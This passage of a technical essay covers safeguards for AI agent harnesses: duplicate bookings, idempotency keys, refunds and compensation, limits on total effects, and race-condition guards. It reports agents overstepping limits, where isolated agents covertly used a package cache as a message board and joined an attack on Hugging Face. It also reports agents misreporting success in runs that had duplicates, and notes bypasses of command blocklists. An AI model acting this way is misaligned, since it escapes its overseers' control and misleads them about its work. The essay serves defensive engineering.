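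Checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Li's proof compares a case where the original request never runs with one where it runs an hour later. During that hour, every check gives the same result in both cases. To guarantee a booking within half an hour in the first case, the agent has to send a second request, so it will also send one in the second case and end up with two rooms.

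Waiting works well when the maximum delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 61% to 1%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

Some precautions made the results worse. Many programs retry failed requests automatically, without involving the model. When Li added this kind of retry, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The stronger models also produced fewer duplicates when the tool had no way to check the result (13%) than when it did (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always answered correctly, which a real one might not do.

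An agent's own report is also a poor way to count effects. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs that had a duplicate.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request. The harness creates a key for the booking, saves it and sends it with the request. The hotel stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the hotel returns the original result instead of booking a second room.

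The hotel has to check and store the key in one atomic step. Otherwise it could check both the original call and its replacement before storing either key, and both would go ahead, just as parallel calls can all pass a budget check.

In Li's standard setup, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. A second setup let agents attach a key to every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. The table shows what share of runs had a duplicate, with four models combined.

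| What happened to the first request | Keys on a few actions | Keys on all such actions |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the keys without special instructions, but not always correctly. When an agent retried a request that was still in progress and used the original key, no duplicates occurred. Of the 56 retries where the first request had no key, 68% produced a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, and both produced duplicates. A harness can prevent these mistakes by assigning the keys itself. MCP's request ID can't serve as the key, because it changes when the client resends a lost request.

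Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a wrapper around tool calls that checks for the intended effect before retrying. The wrapper calculates each key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and the time period. But two sub-agents that book the same room by mistake have different IDs, so their keys differ and the hotel accepts both bookings. An agent that wants two identical rooms in the same period gets only one, because both requests have the same key. If the harness crashes and recalculates the key in the next period, the hotel treats the retry as a new booking.

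Mansoor and colleagues report that the wrapper significantly reduced duplicates in 300 simulated runs with one small model. But they compared it with agents instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so a more careful agent would probably gain less.

A key keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice, but it doesn't stop the request from taking effect once. Resending the request for booking D with the same key is therefore a risky way to find out what happened to it. If the room is already booked, the hotel returns the existing confirmation, but if it isn't, the hotel books it now, after the agents have reached their cap. The harness needs a separate way to look up the booking without creating one.

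### Charging for an unknown outcome

While the outcome of booking D is unknown, the harness still has to count some amount for it. *Agent libOS* counts the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, as it does after a crash, because it never treats a timeout or a missing response as evidence that a call didn't run. Counting the full $100 for booking D brings the recorded total to $1,300.

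The software also uses up any one-time permission for the call and doesn't repeat the call when it restarts. If the service provides a receipt and the developer has added a function to look it up, the software can use the receipt to determine the call's outcome. If the outcome is unknown in a longer task that the software supervises, it stops the task from continuing automatically and flags it for a person's attention.

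Rolling back the harness's records doesn't cancel a booking either. The harness can update all its own records in a single database transaction, but the hotel's records are in another company's system, outside that transaction. If the harness's database fails just after the hotel confirms, the rollback removes the harness's record of the cost, but the room stays booked. For the same reason, restoring an agent from a saved copy doesn't reverse what it did after the copy was made, so the restored agent might book the same room again.

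### Refunds, restored files and sent emails

Compensation means reversing a finished action with another one, such as refunding a payment or restoring a deleted file from a backup. This takes a new call, so a harness that blocks all new calls at the cap would also block the refund. The harness has to exempt these calls or reserve money for them. If cancelling a room costs $20, cancelling bookings B and C reduces the total by $160 instead of $200. A refund also doesn't erase everything that happened. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer initially paid twice.

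Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, automate the process by pairing tools that reverse each other, such as one that books a flight and one that cancels it. The software logs every call. When a call fails, it tries again or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the earlier actions in the log, starting with the latest. Developers can specify the pairs, or a language model can guess them.

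In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs, while an ordinary LangGraph agent failed all three. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, RAC also failed all three. Three runs with each model are too few to establish how reliable RAC is.

RAC assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. This is wrong for email, because canceling the flights doesn't remove the confirmation emails already sent to the passengers. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help with such actions.

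*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that parallel agents make compensation harder because one agent may already have acted on another's result. Suppose one sub-agent books a hotel in Lisbon and another buys a non-refundable flight to get there. Canceling the hotel leaves the user with a flight and nowhere to stay. The paper proposes classifying actions in advance by whether compensation is possible, and requiring explicit authorization for those that can't be reversed.

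The harness often lacks the information to classify calls by whether and how they can be undone. MCP lets a tool's description mark it as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't specify which action would reverse a call, what the reversal would cost or how long it would remain possible. There is also little research on the problem. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

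A harness can delay the effect of actions that can't be reversed. *Cordon* (2026) holds back irreversible actions until it can check the task as a whole. For example, an email could wait in an outbox, and the harness could delete it if the agents reached their cap before it was sent. This doesn't work when the agent needs the result to continue. If the next step depends on the recipient's reply, the harness has to send the email before the task is finished.

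## Limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permitted

Suppose a shop lets its customer-service agent give refunds of up to $100 without approval. The agent misreads a notice about a faulty product and requests 40 refunds of $100 at once. The harness checks each request separately against the $100 limit, so all 40 pass and the shop pays out $4,000. If each request takes 100 output tokens at $15 per million, the output for all 40 costs six cents, which would use up very little of a spending cap on model use.

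Making the refunds one at a time wouldn't help. The rule doesn't count earlier refunds, so it allows the fortieth just as it allows the first. The harness keeps no total here, whereas in the races described earlier it kept one but read it before other calls had been added.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares two systems with the same scoring rules, only one of which keeps a history of an agent's requests. In a test sequence of 500 requests, the system without a history approved all of them because each was valid on its own, while the system with a history approved two. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the design, since a program that evaluates each request separately can't respond to how many there are.

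A limit on effects caps a total of changes in the outside world, such as money moved, messages sent or records deleted. The developer has to choose a unit, a period and the group of agents whose actions count. The shop might allow $1,000 in refunds in any 24 hours across all its agents. If the refunds in the past 24 hours were x₁ to xₙ, a new refund x can go ahead only if

x₁ + … + xₙ + x ≤ $1,000.

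With no earlier refunds that day, 10 of the 40 would go through. The table gives examples of both kinds of rule.

| Effect | Rule for each call | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Money moved | No refund above $100 | $1,000 in refunds in 24 hours |
| Messages sent | No email to more than 5 people | 200 recipients in 24 hours |
| Records deleted | No request to delete more than 10 records | 50 records per task |

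### Counting in the harness or at the service

The harness can enforce the refund limit by using reservations, but it counts only the refunds it sends. If the shop runs three harnesses with a limit of $1,000 each, the agents can refund a total of $3,000, and employees who issue refunds by hand add to that. A script inside one call can also bypass the count if it has the password to the payment service.

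The payment service receives every refund request, whether from a harness, a script or an employee, so it can keep a single total. But it can't group refunds by task unless each request includes a task identifier. Like a model provider's usage total, the service's total also omits anything issued through other services, such as store credit.

| | Limit in the harness | Limit at the service |
|---|---|---|
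| Actions counted | Those the harness sends | All that reach the service |
| Separate limits for each task | Yes | Only if requests identify the task |
| One total across several services | Yes | Only if the services share a record |
| Check and effect in one atomic step | No, so the harness needs reservations | Yes, if the service's developers build it that way |

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example of a check-then-act race that locking the accounts would not prevent. A team has a daily limit of 10 credits and has spent 9. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. The transfers change different accounts and conflict only through the team's total, which reaches 11.

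Peng and Wu's software, MasuGate, requires a service's developers to declare which shared totals each action reads or changes. For a transfer, it uses one database transaction to lock the team's total, check the rule, make the transfer and update the total. Other teams' transfers use separate locks, so they can continue at the same time.

In one test, Peng and Wu sent 256 transfers against a budget that had room for 50. When the software checked the budget at the time of the request and made the transfer afterwards, about 80 went through on average. MasuGate and a single lock on the whole system each allowed exactly 50. The single lock was slightly faster when transfers took almost no time, but when each transfer included 10 milliseconds of work, MasuGate completed 86 a second, compared with 53 for the single lock.

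Another test used a purchasing workflow with limits on each user's daily agent costs, each team's budget and the stock of each item. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept every user within the cost limit, but in every run it let one team exceed its budget and let orders for one item exceed the stock. The toolkit checked and updated its own cost total in one step, but it checked budgets and stock in a separate step before the purchases changed them. MasuGate enforced all three limits.

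These tests used scripts instead of language models, and Peng and Wu chose how often the actions would conflict. The tests show how the limits fail but don't measure how often real agents break them. MasuGate's guarantee holds only if every change to a total goes through MasuGate, so an employee who edits the database directly can still break a limit.

A check can also go out of date while a person is deciding whether to approve an action. Suppose the shop has refunded $800 of its $1,000 limit and a manager is considering a $200 refund. Meanwhile, agents make two $100 refunds. If the manager's approval is final, the total reaches $1,200. If the harness checks the limit again, it has to refuse a refund that the manager has just approved. The harness can avoid both problems by reserving the $200 when it asks the manager, but it then has to refuse the agents' refunds until the manager decides.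 In a test where other transfers competed for the same budget, checking again invalidated every approval, while reservations preserved them all.

MasuGate can't include a payment through an outside bank in its database transaction, just as the harness can't include a hotel booking in its own. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the amount before sending such a payment request, but they leave the full design to future work.

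*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the same reservation open until the outcome of an action is known. The method allows a replacement request only after confirming that the original had no effect and can no longer have one. In a test, the prototype blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The test ran in a small local setup, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work with real payment services.

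### Gift cards spent more than once

Services that check a limit themselves can still fail to enforce it. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes the same race in a withdrawal program, where two simultaneous withdrawals of $99 from an account holding $100 can both pass the balance check. Putting the check and the withdrawal in a database transaction doesn't always prevent this, because some database settings let two overlapping transactions read the same old balance.

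A study of 12 online shop programs, used by about two million websites, found 22 ways to attack them with simultaneous requests. In three of the programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by checking out several orders at once. Seventeen of the 22 attacks would have worked even with the strictest database settings, because the programs didn't group the right steps into a transaction.

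Attackers have used such faults to steal money. In 2014, someone sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and overdrew accounts before the balances updated. The exchange lost all the bitcoins it stored and shut down. *RACEDB*, a later paper by Chen, Kwon and Lee, still describes these races as a significant threat to web applications.

Warszawski and Bailis point out that many shops never notice the fault because their customers rarely send requests at the same time. Parallel agents can trigger it even when nobody is attacking the system. A refund limit that has worked for years with human employees may fail the first time an agent sends 40 requests in one second, so developers should test it with simultaneous requests before relying on it.

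### Facts that change between two calls

Facts other than a total can also change after an agent checks them. For example, an agent might read that an invoice is unpaid, then pay it a few seconds after another agent has paid it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem with tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks designed for a different kind of attack and those with only one call, which left 66. By hand, they labeled 56 of these as vulnerable, meaning that the agent reads something in one call and relies on it in a later one. They then tested three defenses:

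| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that separate a check from an action | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | A program stops the agent at pairs of calls that GPT-4o has labeled as risky | It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
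| Tool fusing | The harness runs both calls of a risky pair as one operation | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defenses, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that agents actually made) that had a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these percentages refer to the 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight tasks to five, which could be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain why 55 of the original plans were vulnerable but only 12% of executed trajectories were.

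The shorter gap is a clearer improvement, since it leaves less time for something to change. But another agent can still pay the invoice within 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong's experiments tested successive calls by one agent, so they don't measure how often parallel agents would interfere with each other in this way.

### Guards that block harmless actions

A service can guard against outdated checks by refusing an action if anything has changed since the agent last looked. But many changes don't affect whether the action is safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such guards block harmless actions.

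In one example, an agent reads that version 17 of a data snapshot has passed validation and is ready to promote for wider use. Before the agent promotes it, another process changes something. A global guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed, and a version guard blocks it if this snapshot's record has changed. A condition guard checks whether the snapshot still meets the requirements for promotion, in the same database operation that promotes it.

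| Change before the action | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone updates an audit field in the snapshot's record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone adds a note to a separate log | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues ran scripted trials of 16 operations, such as deleting files, restarting jobs and granting access. They tested each guard with 1,600 changes that made the action unsafe and 1,600 that were harmless. None of the guards allowed an unsafe action. After harmless changes, the global guard blocked 100% of actions, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none.

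The version guard's 80% block rate for harmless changes depends on the mix of changes in the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 were to the record itself, and the guard blocked the action after all of these and none of the other 320. In a second test, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents worked. As the harmless share of changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of all actions that the guard blocked unnecessarily rose from 5% to 46%.

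When the check ran as a separate step just before the action, it failed whenever a harmful change occurred between the two. Zheng and colleagues forced such changes in the scripted trials. With random timing, unsafe actions occurred in at most 0.2% of attempts because the gap between the check and the action was so short.

The condition guard protects only against problems that its conditions cover. It allowed every unsafe action in five further cases outside those conditions. In one of them, an agent added workers to a computing job after the shared worker quota had run out. The other two guards also missed this case because the quota was stored separately from the job's record. The 40 refunds present the same problem because nothing about an individual order changes when the shop reaches its refund limit.

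Adding the missing condition may not be enough. In another of the five cases, an agent deletes a file that another process has just started to use. When the guard required that nothing else be using the file, it stopped the deletion if the other process had already recorded its use. But when the two operations overlapped, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. Making both operations take the same lock before checking prevented the deletion every time and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

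A version guard also needs a reliable version number. When the guard used the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 44% of its requests. When the guard used the harness's record instead, there were no unsafe actions in the same test.

The message an agent receives after a refusal affects what the agent does next. The models tried the unsafe action again in 48% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, they retried it in 1.6%. All four models in this test were small, so larger ones may respond differently. For the refunds, a message such as "daily refund limit of $1,000 reached" would be more useful than "request refused".

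### Harmful totals that nobody listed

A more basic weakness of limits on effects is that a developer can cap only the totals that someone has thought of. Actions can also combine to cause harm while every total stays under its cap. For example, an agent that reads 500 customer records and sends them to a stranger in one email may stay within the limits for both reading and email.

Lists of forbidden actions have a similar weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. A limit that counts uses of one delete command can fail in the same way, because a program can delete files with other commands. Counting deletions in the file system avoids this particular problem.

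Agents can also use a permission in ways that nobody expected. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted messages by creating directories in a software cache, which required only the permissions for installing packages.

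METR's main findings mention budgets for individual tasks but no limit on the agents' combined actions, and the investigation didn't cover how well safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's investigation into why its existing safeguards failed, but that doesn't establish whether they included such a limit. The incident shows that the total across agents can matter, but it isn't evidence that a limit on that total failed or would have worked.

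A broad limit can cover actions that nobody listed. For example, a harness could allow 20 calls an hour to any tool that isn't marked as read-only, unless the developer has set another limit for that tool. But the same limit would then apply to labeling a support ticket and deleting a customer's account, so an agent with 300 tickets to label would need about 15 hours.

Another approach is to list what a task requires and forbid everything else. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that writes such rules for each task. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, a simple list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien can instead require the agent to look up the past week's transactions first, then send money only to a sender and in an amount listed there. As described, this rule would still let the agent send the same refund 40 times,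 so it also needs a limit on the total. The rules can also be wrong, and *Balkanization* notes that none of the enforcement methods it reviews deals with such mistakes.

Even a limit on the right total can block legitimate work. Suppose the shop's customers are due $600 in refunds on a normal day and $1,500 on a busy one. The table shows the effect of three daily limits.

| Daily limit | Most the agents can refund in a day | Legitimate refunds blocked, normal day | Legitimate refunds blocked, busy day |
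|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

The $2,000 limit never blocks a legitimate refund on these days, but it lets a faulty agent pay out twice as much as the $1,000 limit. The shop can use the $1,000 limit and still pay legitimate refunds if it holds refunds above the limit for a manager instead of refusing them. In that case, 10 of the 40 refunds would go out immediately and 30 would wait.

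This works only if the manager has time to examine the requests. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which monitors caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, would produce about 290 false alarms, and a manager reviewing that many may start approving requests without reading them. The $1,000 refund limit would involve the manager only on busy days or when something had gone wrong.
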